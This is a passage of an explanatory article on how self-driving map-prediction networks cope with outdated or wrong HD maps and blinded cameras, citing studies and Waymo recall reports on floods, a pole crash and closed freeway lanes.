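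Both teams tested misplaced photographs with cameras that worked normally, so the network could still use the live image to correct the lines. Neither reports a test that combines a misplaced photograph with dark or snow-covered cameras. ReSMap's 40.1 mAP with all cameras dark depended on a correctly placed photograph. A steady sideways error of 0.8 metres would by itself put every correctly traced lane line outside the half-metre threshold, and the network could not detect that error from black images.

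## Experiments with wrong and outdated maps

A car that knows its position to the centimetre can still use a map that is wrong. The city may have opened a side street that the map lacks, or closed one that it still shows. Road crews may have repainted two lanes as one lane and a cycle path. After a positioning fault, the software may load the map of another street. A network has more evidence against a map of the wrong street, which differs from the camera images almost everywhere, than against a map with one outdated lane line, which differs only in a narrow strip.

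### How often streets change

In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) searched thousands of hours of driving data from a test fleet for lasting changes to lanes and pedestrian crossings. They divided six American cities into tiles of 30 by 30 metres. Of the tiles that cars had visited at least five times in five months, 0.68% changed in Pittsburgh, 0.46% in Washington and 0.07% in Palo Alto. At Pittsburgh's rate, about two tiles along a 10-kilometre route would change in that time.

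A car has an estimated chance of about 1 in 18,000 of meeting a changed tile at any given moment. If each tile covers 30 metres of driving, that is one encounter every 540 kilometres. Changes to lanes appear in almost nine out of ten frames that contain a change, partly because a moved lane line stretches over more frames than a crossing does.

These figures exclude cones and temporary closures, which Lambert and Hays assign to object detectors. Even so, they show why it is hard to train a network not to rely too much on the map. The map is nearly always right, so training on real maps rewards a network for following them.

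### A road missing from the map

*NavMapFusion*, which Monninger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed at Mercedes-Benz and three universities, predicts lane dividers, boundaries and crossings from six cameras and the road centre lines in OpenStreetMap. It uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. During training, software adds random noise to the coordinates of the true lines:

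$$X_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,X_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

X₀ is the true coordinates, ε is the noise, and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows. At ᾱ = 0.81, the network receives 0.9 times the true coordinates plus 0.44 times the noise. It learns to estimate the noise in order to remove it. On the road, it starts from pure noise and denoises it in five steps. Each layer of the network uses the street map first and the camera features second, so the map acts as a prior and the cameras correct it.

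The team trained on some nuScenes streets and tested on others. The table shows mAP without and with the street map. The distance thresholds are stricter for the two smaller areas than for the three larger ones.

| Area around the car | Without map | With map | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 × 30 m | 35.6 | 35.6 | 0% |
| 80 × 40 m | 20.9 | 21.9 | 5% |
| 100 × 50 m | 22.4 | 26.6 | 19% |
| 120 × 60 m | 11.8 | 18.0 | 53% |
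| 150 × 75 m | 6.1 | 9.6 | 57% |

Within 30 metres ahead and behind, the cameras work well, and adding a centre line does not improve the average score. Scores for road boundaries rose by 2.0 points, but those for crossings and dividers fell slightly. The map helps where the cameras struggle, just as HDNET's stored road mask helped with distant lidar points. However, the 57% improvement is only 3.5 points, because the starting score was very low.

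To simulate a map with missing roads, the team randomly deleted street-map lines during testing. When more than 70% of the lines were gone, the network did worse than it would have without a map. Such a map contains no false roads, so the harm must come from the gaps. In training, places without a line in OpenStreetMap rarely had a road, so the network presumably learned to treat a blank space as evidence that no road was there.

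Deleting 10% of the lines during training made the network more robust at every level of deletion and reduced its performance only slightly when the map was complete. That reduction was the smallest of any remedy in the study, probably because a map with a few gaps is still useful everywhere else.

In one night scene, the cameras barely capture two intersections. With the street map, NavMapFusion draws the road behind the car, which the version without a map misses. It also omits a left turning ahead that the street map lacks. Monninger and colleagues present this omission as over-reliance on the map. However, the version without a map missed the turning too, so the scene shows the map failing to help but doesn't show it overriding anything the cameras had found.

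### The map of another street

NavMapFusion also tests its model with maps of the wrong place. One test used maps of random points in the mapped area, which might not be near a road. The other used the map from a different nuScenes recording, as if the software had failed to update the car's position.

| Training | Right map | Random point | Another recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right maps only | 26.6 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
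| 10% of maps from random points | 25.9 | 24.4 | – |
| 10% of maps from other recordings | 24.7 | – | 24.0 |

Without a map, the score was 22.4. The ordinary network scored lower than that with both kinds of wrong map, and lowest with the map from another recording. Such a map always shows a road under the car, so it looks plausible, while a map of a random point may show no road there.

Monninger and colleagues suggest that diffusion suits this task because outdated map lines resemble the noise that diffusion removes. A fall from 26.6 to 17.8 is hard to reconcile with that, since the cameras were working and the whole map was wrong. They report a comparison with a conventional network only for correct maps, from which diffusion gained more (21% against 14%).

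After training with 10% wrong maps, the network's score hardly depends on which map it gets, but the same would be true of a network that ignored its map. The retrained network beats the version without a map by 2.3 points when given the right map and by 1.6 points when given a map from another recording. A map of some other street can't show where this street's lanes are, so those 1.6 points must have another source, such as general information about what roads look like or a side effect of the training. Only the remaining 0.7 points clearly depend on having the right map, compared with the 4.2 points that the right map added over having none before retraining.

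So most of this robustness probably came from ignoring the map. Retraining with wrong maps from random points was milder, leaving a gap of 1.5 points between right and wrong maps and a score of 25.9 with the right one. The study doesn't report how the retrained networks perform with no map, which would be a useful check.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the network receives a wrong map. If scores fall in proportion to the share of wrong maps, the network trained on other recordings scores higher than the ordinary one only when more than about 23% of maps come from the wrong place. The threshold is 14% for the random-point version. Real positioning faults should be much rarer. But an average score is a poor guide to safety, because one road confidently predicted in the wrong place can matter more than many small gains.

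### Training with, without and with imperfect maps

In *Uni-PrevPredMap*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the benefit of the map by varying the network's inputs during training. In half of the training samples, the network gets only camera images. In 30% it also gets its own earlier predictions, and in 20% it gets those predictions plus an HD map. About half of the elements in that map are out of place, by up to 6 metres. The table compares this with training on less varied inputs, and the map in its last column has the same kind of displacement.

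| Conditions during training | mAP without map | mAP with map |
|---|---|---|
| Always a map | 16.6 | 82.9 |
| Cameras alone, or with a map | 60.6 | 77.4 |
| Earlier predictions, with or without a map | 69.0 | 84.4 |
| All three conditions | 74.0 | 80.9 |

The network that always had a map in training was nearly useless without one. Adding camera-only samples to the training of the network in the third row raised its score without a map by 5.0 points and lowered its score with a map by 3.5. This is a much better trade-off than NavMapFusion's, although the two systems started from very different maps.

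The team then tested the full version with faults that were mostly absent from its training.

| Map given to the network | mAP | Gain over an empty map |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85.6 | 11.6 |
| Up to 10 false elements added | 85.2 | 11.2 |
| Up to 10 elements missing | 82.5 | 8.5 |
| Single elements moved by up to 3 m | 81.9 | 7.9 |
| Single elements moved by up to 9 m | 80.3 | 6.3 |
| Whole map turned by up to 15° | 77.0 | 3.0 |
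| Whole map stretched or shrunk by up to 20% | 77.0 | 3.0 |
| Whole map moved by up to 3 m | 77.0 | 3.0 |
| Whole map moved by up to 9 m | 74.6 | 0.6 |
| Empty | 74.0 | – |

None of the map faults lowered the score below the one with an empty map. The network also still seems to make some use of the map, unlike the retrained NavMapFusion, since it scored 11 points higher with a perfect map than with one that is up to 9 metres off. Even with the perfect map, it fell more than 14 points short of a perfect score, because it had never trained on an accurate map and so couldn't have learned when to copy one.

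The mild effect of missing elements doesn't rule out over-reliance on the map. Some loss is unavoidable, because deleting an element removes a correct hint. The network relies too much on the map if it finds a deleted crossing less often than it would with no map at all, and an average over all elements can't show whether this happens. The average also can't show how many of the false elements ended up in the prediction.

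Another reservation is that the network may have been tested on streets it saw in training. The baseline scores match those on the official nuScenes split, where training and test streets overlap, so the network may have corrected bad maps partly from memory, which it couldn't do in a new neighbourhood.

Peng and colleagues also mirrored a whole map across the car's initial direction of travel, so that a left turning became a right turning. This produced a plausible map that contradicted the scene. They give no score for this test, but in the example they show, the predicted roads followed the real street and were somewhat noisier than with the correct map.

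### Scripted faults and real ones

Nearly all of these faults came from software that altered a correct map. Immel, Fehler and colleagues (2024) object in *M3TR* that real streets don't change that way. A new cycle lane, for example, invalidates a group of neighbouring map elements and leaves the rest of the map intact, rather than shifting half of the lane lines by random distances.

They instead remove whole groups of map elements and have the network complete the map. They score only the missing elements, because a network can copy the ones it was given. Their single network for all cases scored as follows on separate streets in Argoverse 2.

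| What remains of the map | mAP on missing elements |
|---|---|
| Everything except the car's own lane | 56.5 |
| Everything except the car's own road | 55.0 |
| Only lane centre lines | 51.2 |
| Only road boundaries | 49.9 |
| Nothing | 47.9 |

The top two rows look better partly because the missing elements lie close to the car, where cameras work best. The rows for centre lines and boundaries allow a fairer comparison. Averaged over the same types of element, the score without a map is about 47, so accurate centre lines add nearly 4 points and boundaries add between 2 and 3. Training on partial maps also raised the score without a map from 46.5 to 47.9, so making a model robust to gaps doesn't have to reduce its accuracy.

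But M3TR assumes that something else has already found and removed the invalid elements. Its input maps have missing elements but never false ones, so it avoids the hardest part of the problem. The nuScenes test in *Driving with Prior Maps* (Zeng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) has a similar weakness. The paper criticises an earlier system for simulating old maps by shifting and erasing elements of the correct one, but its own "existing" map is the correct map with all crossings and dividers deleted and the exact road boundaries kept.

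Real changes are much harder for networks to handle than artificial ones. In *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models* (2024), Bateman, Xu and colleagues at the delivery-robot company Nuro gave networks the company's 2020 map and camera and lidar data from 2023. The study covers 1,240 scenes in which the street had changed enough for Nuro to survey it again. Networks trained on slightly altered maps scored about 99 mAP on similar artificial faults, but 86 on the real changes.

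The best network's score of 86.5 overstates how well it used its sensors to correct old maps. A network trained only on correct maps learned to copy its input map and ignore the sensors, yet it still scored 82.4 on the real changes because most of each old map remained valid. Camera and lidar data therefore recovered less than a quarter of the 17.6 points that copying missed.

In the pictures, the network handled a new driveway or a moved kerb, but it reverted to the 2020 layout where the city had added medians to an intersection or built a new road. Training with more severe map errors didn't fix this. Shifting map elements by typically 2 metres during training lowered the score on real changes to 81.1, which is worse than copying the old map.

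Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025), in *ArgoTweak*, addressed the training data. They edited the maps for about 800 drives from the *Trust, but Verify* dataset by hand, so that each looked like a believable earlier state of the street. For testing, they took 111 drives with real outdated maps and drew the correct new map for each. (Peng and colleagues write that no public benchmark pairs genuinely outdated maps with sensor data, but ArgoTweak had done so the year before.)

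A network trained on scripted edits was 36.0 percentage points less accurate at recognising real changes than scripted ones. For a network trained on the handmade maps, the drop was 3.5 points. The realism of the map errors used in training evidently matters more than their size.

Networks trained with random noise, scripted edits or handmade edits had similar ordinary mAP, between 71.5 and 77.7, although their predicted maps looked very different. Only the network trained on handmade edits reproduced complex changes, while the others kept unchanged parts more stable. When Wild and colleagues scored changed and unchanged elements separately, one of their networks got 79.0 on unchanged elements and 10.4 on changed ones. The second score is strict, because the network had to label each element as changed as well as draw it correctly. Even so, a system can have a high average score and fail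 at almost every place where the map is wrong.

### Detecting that the map is out of date

If the car could tell which parts of its map were outdated, it could discard them and follow the rest. Lambert and Hays trained a network for the simpler task of detecting whether anything within 20 metres had changed. The network takes the front camera's photograph, a drawing of the map from the same viewpoint, and another network's pixel labels for road, markings and crossings. They trained it on six kinds of scripted change. The table gives the average of its accuracy on changed scenes and its accuracy on unchanged ones, so guessing scores 50%.

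| Input | Scripted changes | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Map alone | 84% | 54% |
| Map and photograph | 86% | 68% |
| Map, photograph and pixel labels | 84% | 72% |

The first row shows much of the problem with scripted faults. A network that received no camera image still scored 84% on them, because the edited maps contained signs of editing, such as lopsided crossings. Learning to spot these signs doesn't help with a real outdated map, which lacks them because it was correct when someone drew it.

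Randomly withholding the map or the pixel labels in training raised the best result on real changes to 73%, with 72% of changed and 74% of unchanged scenes correct. Lambert and Hays consider this far too inaccurate for use in a vehicle, and because changes are rare, most alarms would be false. In Pittsburgh, about 7 in 1,000 tiles have changed after five months. The detector would find 5 of them and raise about 260 false alarms, so about one alarm in 50 would be correct. A car that dropped its map at every alarm would lose a correct map on a quarter of the road. A fleet operator could use the detector better by waiting until several cars had reported the same spot, provided that their errors differed.

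*RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that detects changes, corrects the car's position and updates a shared map at the same time. On added and removed crossings, the system caught 48.9% of changed cases and got 66.0% of unchanged ones right. The average of 57.4% is not far above guessing, although the paper calls this performance robust. Leaving out the map elements that the system judged outdated did improve localisation, reducing the average sideways error from 16 to 12.5 centimetres.

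Detecting that a map is out of date doesn't show where the new lane lines are. *SceneEdited*, a 2026 dataset for updating three-dimensional maps, was created because methods for detecting changes have advanced much faster than methods for updating maps.

### A wrong map and a dark camera

The tests of camera failure used correct maps, and the tests of wrong maps mostly used working cameras. The dangerous case is a street where the kerb has moved and snow or darkness hides the new one. By Bayes' rule, a camera blinded by snow leaves the old map's probability almost unchanged. None of these studies gives a score for that combination. NavMapFusion shows one example, a night scene. Peng and colleagues show imperfect maps at night and in rain, where the map made the predictions clearer and more complete, but they don't report how often it also made them wrong.

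Encounters with outdated map data in poor visibility may not be rare. If a car meets a changed tile every 540 kilometres and does a tenth of its driving in poor visibility, it meets both together about every 5,400 kilometres. A fleet that drives 100,000 kilometres a day would have some 18 such encounters daily, most of them presumably harmless. This assumes that the two are independent, which may not hold in a snowy winter, when snow keeps cameras from detecting new road paint and the old map stays in use for longer. A change detector may also be unable to distinguish a crossing buried under snow from one that has been removed.

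Hiding the camera features during training makes a network rely more on the map, while supplying wrong maps makes it rely less on the map, so separate tests of the two remedies can't predict their combined effect. NavMapFusion's best score, 27.2, came from a version with camera features blanked out in 30% of training. The tests with wrong maps started from the version without this blanking, which scored 26.6, so how the more map-dependent version performs with a wrong map is unknown.

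If the map is wrong and the cameras can't see the kerb, no training will enable a network to locate it. At best, training could make the network less confident in lines that only the map supports, so that the car slows down.

Researchers could test this with existing data and software. They could take ArgoTweak's 111 drives with real outdated maps, darken the images or add snow with MapBench's software, and compare the old and new maps on both clear and degraded images. They would need to score the changed elements separately and count the old lines that the network copied. Ordinary mAP could be high even in the worst outcome, because a network that copied the entire old map in the dark would still get most of the street right.

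## Evidence from vehicles on public roads

A car on a public road can encounter fresh snow, darkness and an outdated map on the same evening, a combination that laboratory tests have not yet covered. Because mistakes on public roads can damage cars and injure people, some of them appear in official records. The most detailed records concern Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. It runs thousands of robotaxis (driverless taxis) in the United States and files a recall report with the federal regulator when it finds a safety defect.

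Such records can show that a map fault contributed to a particular crash, but not how much maps help overall, because nobody repeats the same drive under the same conditions without the map. If a map keeps a car in its lane under snow, there is no crash and nobody files a report. Companies also choose which successes to publicise, and a recall covers only what the company or the regulator judges to be a defect.

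Crash statistics don't show how much maps contribute to safety. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites Waymo's figure that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But those cars also have lidar, radar, cameras and staff who can assist remotely, and Waymo takes them off the road in storms.

### How companies use maps, and what they disclose about snow

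Before Waymo opens a service in a new city, people drive its vehicles through the streets to make detailed maps, according to Smart Cities Dive. How much the cars rely on those maps in snow is not public. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes heated, self-cleaning sensors, software that distinguishes snow, slush and ice from ordinary road surface, and automatic changes to speed and braking when the tyres lose grip. It doesn't mention maps, but it is a short promotional piece, so the omission isn't evidence that maps play no part.

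Most of the abilities on that page concern things that no survey could have recorded, but one resembles a prior. Each car gathers weather data and shares it with the rest of the fleet in the city, so if one car detects ice on a bridge, the next has a warning before it gets there. This shared data would be far more current than any map of kerbs and lane lines.

By late 2025, Waymo had reported tens of thousands of miles of driving in snow and more than 100 million fully autonomous miles overall. The snow miles equal less than 0.1% of the autonomous total, and Waymo doesn't state how many of them were driven without a human at the wheel.

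Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, told Westword that self-driving cars must rely on maps and the vehicles around them when snow covers the lane markings. Zhu said the cars also struggle on unevenly ploughed roads because their software has difficulty with subtle cues such as kerb edges and snowbanks. Lidar should at least help with the snowbanks, which stood out clearly in the January scans of a highway exit and roundabout.

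In 2016, Ford presented winter tests of the map-based approach, carried out in Michigan with lidar-equipped cars (Fortune, 2017). Ford said at the time that the cars carried 3D maps made in good weather. When snow hid the road, they found their position by matching lidar data to landmarks above the ground, then took the lanes from the map. Essentially the same method later located a car to within a few centimetres in a Toronto snowstorm. The Michigan tests were a demonstration and did not compare driving with and without the map.

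Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance cameras, makes its maps from data that customers' cars collect. The cars upload compact descriptions of lane lines, road edges, signs and the paths that drivers took, and Mobileye's software merges many drives into one map. This lets it resurvey busy streets constantly and cheaply. But snow can delay these updates until it thaws, and merging many drives doesn't remove errors that all the cameras make.

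Tesla's driver-assistance system detects lanes with cameras, without lidar or a surveyed HD map. It also uses a coarse road map, which is in effect an SD map used as a prior. Tesla's engineers explained at a public presentation in 2022 that their lane network receives hints from this map, such as the number of lanes and how they connect inside junctions.

### Weather that stops the cars

Waymo wrote in 2025 that its cars could already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was still validating them for snow. Spokesperson Ethan Teicher told Smart Cities Dive that the company would pause operations in snowfall "outside of the scope of our technology". Waymo then operated in five cities, none of them especially snowy.

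Waymo has since expanded north. It began offering public rides in Denver on 1 September 2026 (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*) and started driverless tests in Detroit in October (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). These launches show that Waymo is willing to operate in cities with hard winters, but not that its cars can drive when snow has buried the lane markings.

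Storms still interrupt the service. Waymo paused rides in the San Francisco Bay Area from 23 November 2026 because of forecast storms and unusually high tides. City officials had asked everyone to avoid nonessential travel, as KJLH's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) notes, so the pause alone doesn't show that the cars would have failed. But NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026) reports that stalled Waymo cars had caused disruption in heavy rain the week before, without explaining why they stalled.

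Flooding led to a recall earlier in the year. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The report doesn't give the time of day. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles that may slow but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads.

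Waymo attributes this to how the car responded to the water, which its sensors had detected, and not to the map. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, partly through weather rules and partly by changing the maps. A map normally shows the car where it can drive, but here the company used it to exclude places, which works even if the sensors miss the water.

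Despite the restrictions, another empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck during storms in Atlanta on 20 May, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. By the next day, Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston; service in San Antonio had already been suspended. The Atlanta road may have been a slower road that the interim measures didn't cover.

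A map with accurate ground heights could in principle also help a car work out how deep the water is. Still water is level, so if lidar finds the water's edge at a point that the map places 50 centimetres above the lowest part of the road, the water is 50 centimetres deep at that lowest part. Lidar often gets no echo from the water itself, and the stored heights would replace the missing measurements. Waymo's report doesn't indicate whether its cars make this calculation.

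### The utility pole in Phoenix

The clearest case of a map fault happened on 21 May 2024, when a Waymo car on its way to a passenger hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Nobody was hurt, and the car had some damage. The Drive (2024) describes poles at street level, inside yellow lines, along a narrow alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) doesn't state the light or the weather.

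The report lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a crash:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between the pole and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo doesn't define "hard road edge" or "damage score". The first presumably means a boundary that the car must not cross, such as a kerb or wall, and the second an estimate of the harm from hitting an object.

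Because all four conditions were necessary, changing either the map or the score would have ruled out this kind of crash. Waymo changed both, finishing the software update on 3 June and moving all 672 affected vehicles to the new map by 6 June. The recall covers the old map as well as the old software, and a spokesperson told The Robot Report that it addressed "a mapping and software issue". So Waymo identifies the map as a contributor, though it entered "not reported" in the field for the cause.

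The report doesn't establish that the map was out of date. Waymo writes that the mapping work was meant to ensure the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which suggests that someone had left the edge out. One conjecture is that an alley with poles at street level may have no kerb for a mapper to trace, which could explain the omission.

The crash also doesn't look like a failure to detect the pole in poor light, because the system had to detect it in some form to give it a score. In fog or darkness, the map repair would be more valuable than the software change, because a stored edge stays in place when the sensors return too little data to identify a pole. But only the software change helps with poles that are still missing from the map.

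### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. None of the accounts includes the light or weather conditions. Crews often close lanes at night, so some of the incidents may have happened in the dark, but no account lists darkness as a cause.

| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | In six events, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
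| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction |
| 1 October to 6 November | Not given | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame, California | Three cars entered an active construction closure |
| 9 November | Not given | Three more closed-lane incidents |

The Burlingame closure is presumably included in the eight incidents in the row above, but it is unclear whether Waymo counted it as one incident or three.

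The events of April and May led Waymo to recall 3,871 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two reasons why a car might enter a construction zone at speed: it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The report leaves the separate field for the cause empty and doesn't mention the map as a source of the defect.

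The new software, which all the affected cars had by 29 June, was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones in advance. A list of planned closures would be a short-lived map layer, useful in rain or darkness, when cones and signs are harder to detect. The report doesn't explain what form this information takes or whether the cars had any of it before the Phoenix events.

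The repair did not solve the problem. After the Burlingame incident on 5 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The department also said the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

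Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Rivers reports that the one for closed lanes, number 26E086, appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. Waymo attributed the problem to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

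The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. No stored map would have supplied the live information the car lost.

Neither Waymo nor the department has blamed the map for cars entering closed lanes. A map made before the roadworks would show the lane as open, and a car that trusted it too much might drive in. CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* correctly notes that a car has to adjust when the map no longer matches the road, but this is a general point and not a finding about these events. Both reasons in the July report could apply equally to a car without a map, which could also miss a row of cones or swerve between them to avoid something else.

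Waymo could test the idea by replaying the recordings in simulation with the closed lane deleted from the map. If the simulated car then stayed out of the lane, the map had contributed to the error; otherwise, the cause was something else.

Research on outdated maps offers little guidance here, because Lambert and Hays left temporary closures out of their counts of changed streets.

### Detailed maps or live perception

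Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in 2019 that relying on high-precision maps makes a self-driving system brittle, because it can't adapt when the road changes. Bad weather strengthens this argument, because when snow blocks a camera's view, the system usually can't use the camera to correct an outdated kerb line on the map.

Defenders of detailed maps can argue that live data can still overrule the map, as it could in HDNET. Operators can also correct a map across a fleet, as Waymo did within 16 days of hitting the pole, and keep cars off the road in the worst weather. This argument is weaker when a street has changed since the last map update and snow hides the change.

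The main argument for detailed maps is that they supply what live sensors can't recover, such as lane markings under snow. Supporters of map-light design answer that people drive in snow without centimetre-accurate maps by following tyre tracks, other cars and roadside posts. After a heavy snowfall, traffic may also form two lanes where the paint marks three, and a car that kept to the mapped lanes would be in the wrong place. Waymo seems to accept part of this, since it says its cars use the behaviour of other road users.

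This approach works best on a busy road. An empty street in fresh snow has no tracks to follow, and even where there are tracks, they don't reveal a buried pedestrian crossing. The map-light car's network also learns in training where lines usually are, so the car relies on this general knowledge when it can't see the road. A car with a detailed map relies instead on a record of that particular street. General knowledge of roads doesn't go out of date when a city moves one kerb, but it can't include one street's unusual bend.

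It is hard to tell from safety records whether maps help in these conditions, because the companies differ in much more than their maps. In October 2024, the US regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's supervised driving system after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Critics of camera-only cars can reasonably cite those crashes as a reason to consider lidar and radar, but the crashes are poor evidence for maps, which don't show pedestrians.

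The two designs also differ in who can step in when they fail. Tesla's system in that investigation required a driver who was ready to take over, whereas an empty robotaxi has only its software and remote staff. Waymo can suspend a city's service before a storm, but a carmaker whose customers are already on the road has to rely on the driver or the car's own warning. In a sudden snow squall, a rough map that covers every road may be more useful to such a car than a precise one that ends at the city limits. A robotaxi that never leaves its service area needs a map that is still accurate more than it needs wide coverage.
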